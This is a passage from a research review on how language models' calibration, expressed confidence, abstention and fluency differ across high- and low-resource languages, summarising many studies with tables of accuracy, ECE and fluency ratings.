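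The base model still matters. In Tamil, the eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 14 to 18 points of accuracy, while the other 17 lost 3 to 6. Overconfidence grew by an average of 5.3 points in the Qwen3.8 models and 1.5 points in those built on Gemma 4.

The method of translation also affects measured accuracy and calibration. On items that people had translated or written, accuracy fell by 4.1 points and overconfidence grew by 1.9. On items that Du and colleagues had translated with a language model, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points and overconfidence did not grow. Because the two sets contain different tasks, the researchers also tested the models on human and machine translations of the same questions. On the Tamil reading questions, accuracy was 83.5% with the human translation and 92.6% with the machine translation, while overconfidence was 3.9 points with the human translation and 0.6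 with the machine translation. A machine-translated test set can therefore hide most of the loss in accuracy and calibration, perhaps because the translated text stays close to the English original.

### Which recalibration works

Du and colleagues tried several ways to correct the models' confidence. Temperature scaling with 500 labelled items per language reduced the average ECE outside English from 4.1 to 2.9 points and removed nearly all the average overconfidence. With 200 items the ECE was 3.2, but with 50 it stayed at 4.1.

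Choosing the temperature on English items requires no labelled data in the other language. It brought the ECE close to 3.0 in the models built on Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, compared with 2.4 when the temperature was chosen on items in the language itself. But it overcorrected, leaving the models 2.1 points underconfident on average. In the two models built on Qwen3.5, it raised the ECE from 4.8 to 13.6, and even a temperature chosen on items in their own languages made their calibration worse.

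These ECE values depended heavily on how the answers were grouped. When Du and colleagues computed the ECE within each kind of task and then averaged the results, it was 7.2 points in English and 9.5 in Tamil. When they pooled all the tasks, so that errors in opposite directions could cancel out, the order reversed, with 5.2 points in English and 5.0 in Tamil.

Temperature scaling cannot correct a decline in how well a model's probabilities rank correct answers above incorrect ones. This ranking, measured by AUROC, averaged 0.89 on the English items and 0.87 on the same items in the other languages, and in Tamil it fell from 0.90 to 0.85. Developers can restore 95% accuracy among accepted answers by choosing a new threshold for each language, for which 200 labelled items are nearly enough, but the model then rejects more answers. It accepts 85% in English, 73% on average in the other languages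 and 60% in Tamil, so Tamil speakers would get fewer usable answers at the same reliability.

Additional training had mixed effects. Before tuning, Gemma 4 was about as confident in the other languages as in English, although its accuracy was 2.8 points lower. Tuning on decision tasks lowered its ECE outside English from 17.1 to about 10, whereas instruction tuning had made the smaller models' calibration worse. The training data probably explains the difference, since decision tuning trains a model on the probabilities that the test measures, while instruction tuning trains it to write helpful replies.

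Label smoothing also did less well here, with overconfidence growing by 1.8 points relative to English with smoothing and by 1.1 without it. This does not contradict the benefit that Huang and colleagues found, because smoothing can lower overconfidence in all languages without closing the gap between them. The 0.7-point difference is also smaller than the 1.0 points that Du and colleagues treat as noise.

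## What models say about their own certainty

Readers do not see the probabilities behind a model's answer, but the answer can include a warning, such as a percentage, a hedge like "probably" or a refusal. To protect speakers of low-resource languages, these warnings would have to become more frequent as accuracy falls.

GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, gave almost no sign of uncertainty in its answers. In *Confidently Wrong*, Krause, Tufa and colleagues (2023) asked it the same 1,000 trivia questions in six languages. One native speaker per language corrected the machine-translated questions, graded the answers and noted whether each answer sounded confident or uncertain, or admitted ignorance.

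| Language | Right | Confidently worded |
|---|---|---|
| English | 83% | 99% |
| German | 78% | 99% |
| Dutch | 74% | 99% |
| Spanish | 70% | 98% |
| Hindi | 13% | 100% |
| Amharic | 0.5% | 28% |

The other 72% of the Amharic answers were unintelligible, and no answer in any language was a form of "I don't know." Even the 13% for Hindi overstates accuracy in that language, because nearly a fifth of the replies to Hindi questions were in English. Of those English replies, 44% were right, compared with about 5% of the rest.

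The model's probabilities gave some indication of whether its answers were right, which its wording did not. In every language except Hindi, answers with higher probabilities were somewhat more often right (correlations of 0.23 to 0.40). But Krause and colleagues did not ask the model how sure it was, so their test covers only the doubts it expressed without being asked.

### How readers turn hedges into numbers

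A percentage can be compared directly with accuracy, but a verbal hedge must first be converted to a number. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi to do this. GPT-5 mini wrote answers to 100 multiple-choice questions in each language, at four levels of confidence from "lowest" to "high". The researchers chose 80 answers per language and recruited ten readers for each. The readers were told to judge how confident the AI seemed in its answer, regardless of whether the answer was right. They gave a lowest and a highest probability, for instance 60% and 90% for "I am quite sure the answer is A".

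Readers disagree about hedges, and a single average would hide this. For each expression, the researchers therefore fitted a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose position and width depend on two parameters. If reader i gives the range from l(i) to u(i), and F(x) is the share of the curve below x, the best curve is the one that maximises

Σ log [F(u(i)) − F(l(i))]

This places as much of the curve as possible inside the readers' ranges. Widely scattered ranges produce a wide curve. But when all the ranges overlap, the sum is largest if the curve shrinks into the overlap, so a narrow curve can make a phrase look more precise than it is to readers.

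The table gives the average lower and upper bounds over all four levels of confidence.

| Readers' language | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 47.2% | 68.8% |
| Chinese | 41.3% | 65.6% |
| Hindi | 39.0% | 68.0% |
| English | 38.7% | 61.3% |
| French | 37.2% | 62.5% |
| German | 36.5% | 60.8% |
| Japanese | 34.3% | 59.9% |

Readers differed most at the extremes. Italian and Hindi speakers gave the weakest expressions higher probabilities than the other groups did, and Japanese speakers gave the strongest expressions lower ones. But English and German speakers gave higher probabilities than Italian and Hindi speakers to expressions one level above the weakest, so a fixed correction for each language would not work.

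Japanese readers also disagreed most among themselves. For a quarter of the Japanese expressions, their ranges fell into two groups that did not overlap, compared with 14% in English and 1% in Chinese. Double hedges caused some of this disagreement. Given a sentence that translates as "I can't assert it, but it may be a", some readers seem to have inferred almost no confidence and others a moderate amount. Users may also disregard a hedge they understand. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models* (2025) reports that they do so more in Japanese than in English, both of which are well-resourced languages.

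The readers are only one source of these differences. GPT-5 mini wrote separate expressions for each language, and its weakest Italian phrases may be stronger than its weakest English ones. The researchers also removed annotators who gave a strong expression a lower bound below 40% or a weak one an upper bound above 60%, which excluded three of the ten Hindi speakers, two Chinese speakers and one Japanese speaker. Some of these people were probably careless, but others may have understood the expressions differently, in which case the study understates the variation.

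### Probabilities, repeated answers, hedges and percentages

Terranova and colleagues then compared four kinds of confidence in 23 variants of open models from five families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used another 1,000 multiple-choice questions per language. A program scored each new hedge by averaging the values of the most similar expressions that people had rated. Its scores differed from the human readings by 7.5 points on average.

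The probabilities models assigned to the option letters were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten repeated answers, then hedges, and lastly stated percentages. When stating percentages, models favoured multiples of five and sometimes went below 25%, the expected accuracy of guessing at random among four options.

The probabilities behind the answer were also less well calibrated when the prompt asked for a hedge. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the option letters was 0.11 with a plain prompt and 0.28 with a prompt that requested a hedge and showed five examples. The examples may account for part of the increase, because they teach the model that hedges have little to do with being right. One of them correctly names antihistamines as a treatment for allergies, "with very little confidence".

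The scoring also slightly disadvantages hedges, because it spreads each one over all the confidence groups that its curve covers. Suppose readers place a hedge evenly between 40% and 80%, and 60% of the answers that carry it are right. The average reading matches the accuracy, but a quarter of the weight falls in each of the groups centred on 45%, 55%, 65% and 75%. These differ from 60% by 15, 5, 5 and 15 points, so the ECE is 0.10, whereas it would be zero for a stated 60%.

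The order changed when the models had to write their own answers. The researchers removed the options from 500 questions per language and gave the questions to five instruction-tuned models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The ECE was now 0.490 for hedges and 0.537 for the average probability of the answer's tokens. Token probabilities do worse here partly because they track fluency, as in the maths solutions that Zhou and colleagues tested.

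In free text, a model's hedges are a better guide to whether its answer is right than its token probabilities, but both are poor. The models answered 25% to 28% of the questions correctly. If they were overconfident throughout, their average confidence was about 74% measured by hedges and 81% measured by token probabilities. AUROC was 0.564 for hedges and 0.554 for token probabilities, so neither separated right answers from wrong ones much better than chance. Some of the low accuracy may come from removing the answer options, because a question that begins "Which of the following" has no clear answer without them.

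### English keeps its lead among well-resourced languages

English had the best average calibration in the multiple-choice test, significantly better than every other language except French. The same was true of accuracy, so Terranova and colleagues checked whether accuracy explained the difference in calibration. They fitted one statistical model that predicted ECE from the language, the language model and the method, and a second that also included accuracy. Accuracy explained a good part of the variation, but language was still a significant predictor in the second model (p < 0.000001).

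The remaining effect was strong for hedges, though converting them into numbers may account for some of it. Italian readers gave different probabilities from English readers, so a model that used equivalent hedges in both languages would still receive different confidence values. The calibration of stated percentages depended more on accuracy and tended to be worse where models were less accurate. Instruction tuning improved the calibration of hedges and percentages but worsened that of the internal measures.

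All seven languages in this study, including Hindi, count as high-resource. If English has an advantage over German and Japanese, one would expect a larger advantage over Amharic, but the study does not test that. It also has no readers' judgements of hedges in any low-resource language, and without them it is impossible to tell how much confidence a hedged answer in Amharic conveys.

### Different models favour different methods

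Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MLINGCONF*, found a different ranking of methods for one of their two main models. They tested the models on factual questions, maths problems, common-sense choices and scientific facts in English, French, Chinese, Japanese and Thai. Besides token probabilities and stated confidence, they used a method called p(True), which prompts the model with its own answer, asks whether it is true, and takes the probability of "true" as the model's confidence. The table shows the average ECE over the four tasks.

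| Model and method | English | French | Chinese | Japanese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, token probability | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| GPT-3.5, p(True) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5, stated | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, token probability | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, p(True) | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
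| Llama-3.1-8B, stated | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

In all five languages, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities for GPT-3.5 but worse for Llama-3.1. Xue and colleagues attribute this difference to GPT-3.5 being better at following instructions. The poor calibration of stated percentages in small open models may therefore not extend to large commercial ones.

Thai, which has less text than the other four languages, had the worst calibration with every method on GPT-3.5. But the AUROC values hardly differed, averaging 0.69 in English and 0.68 in Thai. A user could trust the ranking of the scores about as much in Thai as in English, but would have to treat each Thai score as too high.

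For questions about one country's culture, history or geography, the local language worked best. Xue and colleagues had GPT-4 write such questions for each language, then tried a prompt in which the model first identifies the relevant language and then answers in it. Accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 77.7% for the best single language, and the ECE fell from 0.12 to 0.10. Because GPT-4 wrote the questions, they probably cover prominent facts, and the gain might be smaller for obscure ones.

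### Percentages in 16 African languages

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) covers the low-resource languages missing from these comparisons. The study tested seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 500 school and professional questions, in English and in professional translations into 16 African languages. The instructions stayed in English. The study measured confidence both from the probabilities the models assigned to the option letters and from the percentages they stated.

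In English, the models' probabilities and stated percentages were about equally well calibrated. In the African languages, the expected calibration error was 0.43 for the probabilities and 0.56 for the percentages. Models chose a different option in 27% of cases when they also had to state their confidence, but the percentages were still less well calibrated on questions where the choice stayed the same. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the percentages had only slightly more calibration error than the probabilities.

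The percentages also barely separated right answers from wrong ones in the African languages, where their AUROC was 0.54, compared with 0.71 in English. The AUROC of the probabilities fell from 0.82 to 0.60. This drop is much larger than in Thai, which suggests that the ranking of answers suffers mainly in languages with far less text, though the models and tasks also differ.

Some of the loss occurs because questions are harder for models in languages such as Wolof, and confidence is a poor guide on hard questions even in English. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy in English matched accuracy in the African languages, the gap in AUROC for stated percentages shrank from 0.17 to 0.03. But most of the gap remained when questions were matched by their difficulty in English. Confidence is less useful to users whatever the cause, but the models were still less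 accurate in the African languages on those matched questions, so the data cannot show whether their confidence is weaker in itself or only because the questions are harder for them.

Grimbly puts a figure on that problem by asking how many questions a model could answer in an African language without making errors more often than it does in English. The model answers its most confident questions first and declines the rest:

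share answered = largest κ for which r(κ) ≤ r(English)

where r(κ) is the error rate among the most confident fraction κ of its answers, and r(English) is its error rate when it answers every English question. Using option-letter probabilities, the average share was 7.6%. With a perfect ranking, the model would give all its right answers first and then add wrong ones until it reached the limit. The share would then equal its accuracy in the African language divided by its accuracy in English, which averaged 51%. Low accuracy accounts for about half of the shortfall and poor ranking for the other half.

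Rescaling the confidence values lowered the ECE of the probabilities from 0.43 to about 0.05 and that of the stated percentages to 0.04. It did not change the ranking of answers by confidence, so the number of answers a model could safely give stayed the same. The reader would see well-calibrated percentages, but nearly all would be low.

### Correct answers that users do not receive

When software passes uncertain cases to a person, a model's low confidence in a correct answer can create unnecessary work. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial decision models, including OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, on the same 1,000 requests in 51 languages. The models had to identify what a user wanted from a digital assistant. Requests with a confidence below 90% went to a person.

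Gpt-6-luna correctly classified a question about the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, but its confidence was 98%, 52% and 30% respectively, so only the English speaker would have got an automatic reply. Overall, it handled 59% of English requests, 36% of Swahili ones and 27% of Javanese ones. It classified 32% of all Swahili requests correctly but held them back, compared with 22% of English ones.

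Lower accuracy justifies some of this caution. However, even among requests that a model got right in both languages, the English version passed the threshold more often, by an average of 9 to 12 percentage points. The problem was not visible in gpt-6-luna's calibration figures, because its expected calibration error (ECE) was similar in all the languages. When each language had its own threshold, set to allow a 5% error rate, the share of requests handled was still 17 to 19 percentage points higher in English.

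Translating requests into English before classifying them nearly closed the gap at the 90% threshold, reducing it to about one point. It also helped with requests that speakers of five African languages had written themselves, so awkward translations out of English do not fully explain the original gap. But recognising a request for the time requires no rare knowledge, and translation would not help with a factual question if the model lacks the fact in every language.

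### Teaching a model when to decline

Most methods for deciding when a model should abstain come from research on English. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested these methods on machine-translated questions in 8 high-resource languages and 7 low-resource ones, including Bengali, Tamil and Nepali. They measured abstain accuracy, the share of questions on which the model either answers correctly or declines when its answer would be wrong.

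For Aya-13B, a multilingual open model, the existing methods scored 8.4 points lower on average in low-resource languages, and one dropped 20.5 points. A method based on stated confidence fell from 61.3% to 48.6% on school and professional questions. The model's confidence scores varied in high-resource languages, but in low-resource ones it gave the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question.

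Feng and colleagues have the model criticise its own answer in several languages. The model proposes an answer, writes a paragraph of feedback on it in each of three related languages, and then uses the feedback to judge the answer true or false. If it judges the answer false, it declines to respond. Feng and colleagues choose the three languages by their similarity to the question's language in grammar, sounds, ancestry and geography. Feedback in different languages disagreed more often than repeated feedback in a single language, and the decisions were most accurate when the feedback disagreed.

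The method outperformed the best earlier one by up to 9.2% in relative terms in low-resource languages. With GPT-4, this meant a rise in abstain accuracy from 62.1% to 67.8%, or 5.7 points. Accuracy in high-resource languages was still about 11 points higher, at 78.5%. Having Aya-13B write the feedback on GPT-4's answers raised the low-resource average further, to 71.5%, but tended to make decisions worse in high-resource languages.

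The model does not decline the same questions in each language, so deciding in English whether to decline and applying that decision to every language would often go wrong. Of the questions it declined in at least one of three high-resource languages, it declined 70.5% in at least two. For three low-resource languages, the figure was 48.4%.

### Can a model tell which feedback to trust?

Feedback can also mislead a model that was right to begin with. Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *CausalAbstain*, try to use it only when it makes enough of a difference. The model first judges its answer true or false three times without feedback, and then three times with feedback in each related language. The procedure compares two quantities:

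direct effect = JSD(verdicts without feedback, coin toss)

feedback effect = JSD(verdicts with feedback, verdicts without feedback)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If the direct effect is at least as large as the feedback effect in every language, the model keeps its original verdict. Otherwise, the final verdict is the majority of all the verdicts given with feedback.

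As long as every verdict is a clear true or false, this selection makes the same decision as a simple count of the verdicts with feedback. Suppose the model leans towards "true" on its own. If feedback turns the majority in some language to "false", it moves the verdicts past an even split, so the feedback effect is always the larger one and the vote goes ahead. If no language's majority turns, the vote would agree with the original verdict anyway. Sun and colleagues report scores 0.6 to 2.3 points above such a count. The difference may come from random variation or implementation details.

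Another method improved on that of Feng and colleagues, raising GPT-4o's abstain accuracy in low-resource languages from 66.0% to 68.7% on school and professional questions and from 69.2% to 71.6% on common-sense questions. With an older ChatGPT model, asking for a confidence score worked better than either method in those languages. This approach reached 59.6% on the school and professional questions, but only 44.7% in better-resourced languages.

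ChatGPT was probably no better in Nepali than in Chinese at identifying which questions it would get wrong. Abstain accuracy rewards a model for declining to answer where most of its answers would be wrong. A model that would get 30% of questions right in a language scores 70% if it declines them all. So scores between 50% and 70% are hard to interpret without knowing the accuracy of the underlying answers, and a method that declines too often can look good in the languages where users already get the fewest answers.

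### How often newer models decline

Without special prompting, newer models hardly ever decline medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) counted explicit refusals among 400 open-ended answers in each of nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused about 2 of its 3,600 questions, o4-mini 1 and Gemini-3-Flash none. The older GPT-4o refused about 16, 14 of them in Swahili or Zulu, but no more than 2% of the questions in either language. Some refusals may result from a company's safety rules rather than a lack of knowledge. The count excludes hedged answers, so it does not show how often the models expressed doubt in other ways.

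Models do not always refuse more often in languages with less text. In the biography tests by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4 declined far fewer requests in Bengali than in Spanish.

Prompts can make models decline more often, but the models then also decline some questions they should have answered. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested this with solvable and unsolvable maths problems in English, French and Greek. With a standard prompt, most models rarely recognised that a problem had no solution, and only the two Qwen3 models declined a substantial share of the unsolvable problems, about a quarter. All the models recognised more of them when the prompt warned that a problem might have no solution. With that warning, Gemma 4 and the Qwen3 models caught unsolvable problems about equally often in all three languages, but they wrongly rejected more solvable ones in French than in English,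 and the most in Greek.

By contrast, models adapted to a single language declined to answer most often in that language. Llama-Krikri-8B did so in Greek and French-Alpaca-8B in French. Both correct and mistaken refusals increased in the model's own language. The adaptation seems to have made the models more likely to decline in that language without making them better at identifying which problems have a solution.

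## Whether text stays fluent when its content is wrong

If a model needs less text to learn a language's grammar than to learn facts, there should be languages in which it writes fluently but makes many factual errors. Readers of such a language would have less reason to doubt those errors than readers of a language in which the model writes clumsily. Testing this requires rating fluency (how grammatical and natural a text reads) separately from truth or faithfulness to a source, and few researchers collect both ratings.

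### Fluent mistranslations

Translation researchers described fluent but wrong output years before ChatGPT. Until the mid-2010s, most translation programs were statistical and assembled sentences from stored phrases. The neural systems that replaced them generate sentences piece by piece, much as language models do. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) compared the two kinds.

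The statistical systems failed visibly. One trained on medical texts turned the German for "Look around you" into "Schaue by dich around". A neural system trained on translations of the Koran turned it into "Take heed of your own souls", which is fluent English but unrelated to the German. Koehn and Knowles warned that such output would mislead people who use translation to get the gist of a text. Not every neural failure was fluent, however, as the system trained on legal texts produced "Sughum gravecorn".

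The systems in those examples had plenty of text, but of the wrong kind. Koehn and Knowles tested the effect of scarcity by training systems on smaller and smaller fractions of a collection of 386 million English words paired with Spanish translations. With about 0.4 million words, the neural system translated a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election into Spanish for "a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination". It scored 1.6 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, while the statistical system scored 16.4. The neural system scored higher than the statistical one only at about 24 million words.

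The claim that fluency outlasts knowledge comes from this experiment, which supports it only weakly. Nobody rated the fluency of the output, and Spanish is not a low-resource language. The system had also learned to write only Spanish, so it could hardly drift into another language the way a multilingual model can.

*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) measured how often such failures occurred in translation systems that covered 100 languages. It counted only translations that were detached from the source text or repeated phrases in a loop, a narrower definition of hallucination than is usual for chatbots. The table gives the share of sentences affected for 64 translation directions into or out of English.

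| Model size | Low-resource, average | Low-resource, median | Medium-resource, average | High-resource, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 418 million parameters | 15.2% | 2.9% | 0.25% | 0.03% |
| 1.2 billion | 12.5% | 1.4% | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| 12 billion | 11.2% | 2.2% | 0.03% | 0% |

The medians are far below the averages, so a few translation directions with very high hallucination rates account for most of the low-resource figure. Models hallucinated more often when translating out of English than into it, with the smallest model doing so in 6.2% and 1.8% of sentences, respectively.

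Loops dominated in the better-resourced languages, and detached translations were more common in the low-resource ones. The researchers describe detached translations as "largely fluent", but their detector measured only how much a system drew on the source sentence, not how well the result read. Some of this output may be fluent because the system repeats whole sentences from its training text, which are as well written as the originals. More than one in eight hallucinated translations into or out of Tamil contained toxic text, and the researchers found exact matches for toxic hallucinations in the web data behind the training set.

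ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, failed in more obvious ways when the researchers put small errors, such as misspellings, into the source text. It often answered in the wrong language or added unwanted text, and in one case it responded that an English sentence could not be translated into Vietnamese.

### When the facts are supplied

Researchers also used translation early on to rate fluency and faithfulness separately. In *Cheetah*, Adebara, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed (2024) had four small models translate 152 short English sentences into Hausa, Swahili and Yorùbá. Fluent speakers rated each translation from 1 to 5 on both qualities. In Hausa, three of the models turned sentences like "Sara did not leave" into "Sara left". Someone reading only the Hausa could not know that the source meant the opposite. But the model the researchers had built for African languages scored best on both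 qualities in all three languages, so better fluency came with better faithfulness.

In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a task that requires no knowledge. They gave nine open-weight models short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak topics and asked for a sentence or two expressing them in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian. Upper Sorbian is a Slavic language of eastern Germany with about 25,000 speakers. Another model, Kimi K3, rated the results from 1 to 5. The table shows average faithfulness.

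| Models | English | Czech or Slovak, facts from the same country | Czech or Slovak, facts from the other country | Upper Sorbian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (over 100 billion parameters) | 4.97 | 4.97 | 4.92 | 4.85 |
| Medium | 4.94 | 4.91 | 4.87 | 4.29 |
| Small | 4.70 | 4.45 | 4.44 | 1.43 |

The large models lost more fluency than faithfulness between English and Upper Sorbian, the reverse of the expected pattern. Their fluency fell from about 4.4 to 3.5 and their faithfulness by only 0.12 points, so they conveyed the facts correctly but in poor Upper Sorbian.

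Kimi had instructions to give a 1 to any output that was in another language or that copied the list of facts unchanged, so the small models' score of 1.43 does not mean that they invented things. A reader would notice either fault at once, and across all nine models, 36% of the Upper Sorbian outputs had a fault of this kind, compared with 0.1% of the English ones.

The fluency scores are less certain than the faithfulness scores. Kimi's fluency ratings agreed only moderately with the researchers' and were half a point stricter on average, though the gap varied between languages. None of the researchers who checked Kimi's ratings spoke Upper Sorbian. They relied on the language's similarity to Czech and Slovak, which helps more with checking names and dates than with judging style.

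This result shows that awkward text can be reliable when a model is only restating its input. It does not refute the claim about knowledge, because the models' input contained the facts.

In the same experiment, Kochelka and colleagues tested whether false content makes writing less fluent by swapping other names, places and dates into 912 lists. Kimi, which was instructed to ignore truth when rating fluency, scored the sentences that models wrote from the false lists only 0.07 points lower than those based on the true lists. Occasionally a model corrected a false detail. Given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620, which made its sentence true but unfaithful to the list.

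### A false answer with good marks in Hausa

Models that answer from memory can give false answers in passable prose. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Hausa examples of how to refuse harmful requests. They tested it on 500 harmful requests and on 200 harmless ones from a collection by native speakers.

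One harmless question was "What is DAHU?" The reference answer describes it as a Hausa food made from millet. The untuned model replied in Chinese. After tuning on all 10,000 examples, the model replied in Hausa that DAHU is an organisation that looks after animals. This answer received the top mark for language quality and the label "helpful".

Google's Gemini gave both marks, and no Hausa speaker checked them. Gemini had the question and the answer but not the reference. Its instructions for rating quality asked for clear, natural Hausa that addresses the question, and did not mention truth. The example shows that an AI judge without an answer key can rate a fabrication highly, but it doesn't show that a Hausa speaker would believe it. The answer also contains a grammatical error, since it uses a masculine verb form with the feminine word for "organisation".

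Lemofouet and colleagues give a few such examples but do not report how many of the well-written answers were false. Well-written answers were uncommon. According to provisional figures, Gemini gave the top quality mark to about a fifth of this version's answers to harmless questions, and the other versions did worse.

Tuning improved the model's Hausa more than its usefulness. Its quality score on harmful requests rose from 0.02 to 0.35 out of 1, while its helpfulness score on harmless ones rose only from 0.256 to 0.260. The two scores come from different prompts, and the tuning data taught refusals rather than facts, so a large gain in knowledge would be surprising. But developers often use this kind of data to improve a model's command of a language, and in the Nigerian statistics test, an Igbo model was rated more fluent but showed no better recall.

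The untuned model also shows that poor fluency can be mistaken for safe behaviour. Gemini rated all 500 of the model's replies to harmful requests as safe, but 96% of them as low in quality. Often the model did not really refuse, but could not write Hausa coherent enough to help.

### Languages that models cannot write

Models also fail to write fluently in the languages with the least text. Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies*, asked Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, all cheaper models in their families, to write about everyday topics in six Southeast Asian languages. Two native speakers per language rated the texts from 1 (largely unintelligible, or in another language) to 5 (natural). The averages below are for prompts that gave only a topic.

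| Language | Fluency, five-word sentences | Fluency, paragraphs | Words not in the language's dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 4.99 | 4.76 | 3% |
| Vietnamese | 4.67 | 4.72 | 2% |
| Javanese | 3.96 | 4.39 | 25% |
| Minangkabau | 3.50 | 3.42 | 37% |
| Acehnese | 3.07 | 2.63 | 41% |
| Hitu | 1.79 | 1.61 | 84% |

Hitu is a small language of the Maluku Islands in Indonesia. The 84% overstates how much of the text was foreign, because the Hitu dictionary has only 1,347 entries and must lack many Hitu words. Even the Javanese dictionary, with over 65,000 entries, lacked a quarter of the words in texts that speakers found fairly natural. The speakers' ratings are better evidence, and they fall just as steeply.

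Some of the lowest scores went to honest replies. When asked to write in Hitu, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied in English that it had no reliable knowledge of the language. The rating guidelines assign a 1 to such replies, and all of its rated Hitu outputs with this prompt scored 1. Excluding Claude raises the average for Hitu paragraphs only to 1.9, so refusals do not explain the low score.

Scores within a language also differ widely between models, which the language's average doesn't show. For Acehnese paragraphs, Gemini scored 4.0, GPT 2.5 and Claude 1.4, so an Acehnese speaker could get readable text from one assistant and gibberish from another.

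Sinanta and colleagues did not check whether any of the texts were true. Their results still limit the claim that text stays fluent when its content is wrong, because a model cannot write fluently in a language it never learned to write.

Fluency ratings by AI judges may also be unreliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the same texts as the speakers, and its ratings for Indonesian nearly matched theirs. Its ratings were higher than the speakers' by about 0.4 points in Vietnamese and Javanese, 0.6 in Minangkabau and Acehnese, and 1.2 in Hitu, where its ranking of the texts correlated only weakly with theirs (0.15). If Gemini similarly overrates Hausa, which this study did not cover, some of the Hausa answers it rated highly would sound worse to a Hausa speaker.

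### Fluency depends on training

How well a model writes a language depends on more than the amount of text in that language. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) compared three models in Norwegian, all based on the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo. One was the developer's own version, tuned mainly for English. The other two started from a copy with extra pretraining on Norwegian text and were then trained in different ways to follow requests.

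One of the two models was trained on English examples that a program had translated into Norwegian. The other learned the format from 1,000 English examples and was then trained on Norwegian prompts. It generated eight answers to each prompt, a judge model scored them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. All the Norwegian answers used to train this second model were therefore its own, with no translations among them.

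Five native Norwegian speakers compared the answers in pairs for fluency alone. Counting ties as half, they preferred the model trained on its own answers to the one trained on translations in 67.5% of comparisons, and to the developer's version in 91.8%. The model trained on its own answers therefore wrote more fluent Norwegian than the developer's version, which had judged those answers during training.

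Training on translated data makes a model's writing less fluent because translations carry over phrasing from the original language. On an automatic fluency score that agreed with the speakers 85.5% of the time, a model trained on the largest translation system's output got 86%, while one trained on the smallest system's output got 68%. Developers commonly tune models for smaller languages on translated examples, so some of the awkward text in those languages may come from tuning rather than a shortage of training text.

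A model's writing was also a poor guide to its understanding. These are four of the eight models that the researchers tried as judges:

| Judge | Norwegian reading questions answered correctly | Fluency score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 90% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 63% |

Of the eight models, the one with the best Norwegian comprehension wrote worse Norwegian than the one with the weakest. Any of the eight could be used to train a fluent model, and the resulting models scored between 92% and 94%.

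Samuel and colleagues defined fluency as independent of factual accuracy and did not test whether their more fluent model had more factual knowledge. Developers can use their method to make text more natural without adding facts. But the method only preserves fluency gained in pretraining, so it requires a good deal of text in the language, which is available for Norwegian but not for Hitu.

### Where fluency is a warning and where it is not

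None of these studies rated both fluency and factual recall in the same answers across many languages. Any grouping of languages by these two measures therefore has to combine results from different models and questions, so the boundaries between groups are approximate.

Models are both fluent and accurate in English, Spanish and other well-resourced languages when the subject is widely documented. The same is probably true of Indonesian and Vietnamese, although the evidence covers only fluency. The subject matters as much as the language, since models write excellent English about Nigerian health statistics but get most of them wrong.

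Models are most likely to write fluent but false text in languages such as Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, which the strongest models now handle well even though they lack many local facts. This evidence comes from the Nigerian statistics test, where most answers were single numbers, so it does not show how well the models would write a paragraph. The same may be true of Javanese, since its speakers gave models good marks but a low share of the facts in older models' biographies was supported. Style helps readers of these languages least in spotting errors, because a false answer may look exactly like a true one.

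Fluency and accuracy both fail in Hitu with all three models tested, in Upper Sorbian with small models, and in Amharic with GPT-3.5. In these cases the reader can usually tell something is wrong, because the model produces garbled text, replies in another language or openly refuses. A reply in another language is not a warning to readers who understand it, however, so a Hitu speaker who also knows Indonesian may take a fluent Indonesian answer at face value.

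The Upper Sorbian text from large models fits none of these groups because it was factually correct but poorly written. A reader who judged it by style would reject correct information.

A language can also change groups as models improve, and fluency may improve before accuracy does. Sinanta and colleagues added three human-written examples and 300 dictionary entries to each prompt, and the average score for Hitu paragraphs rose from 1.6 to 2.8, close to the level for clear meaning in the guidelines. The additions gave the models words and sentence patterns but few, if any, facts about the world. A Hitu speaker would therefore lose much of the warning that poor fluency provides, while the text would be little more accurate.

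## Whether users rely on fluent and confident text

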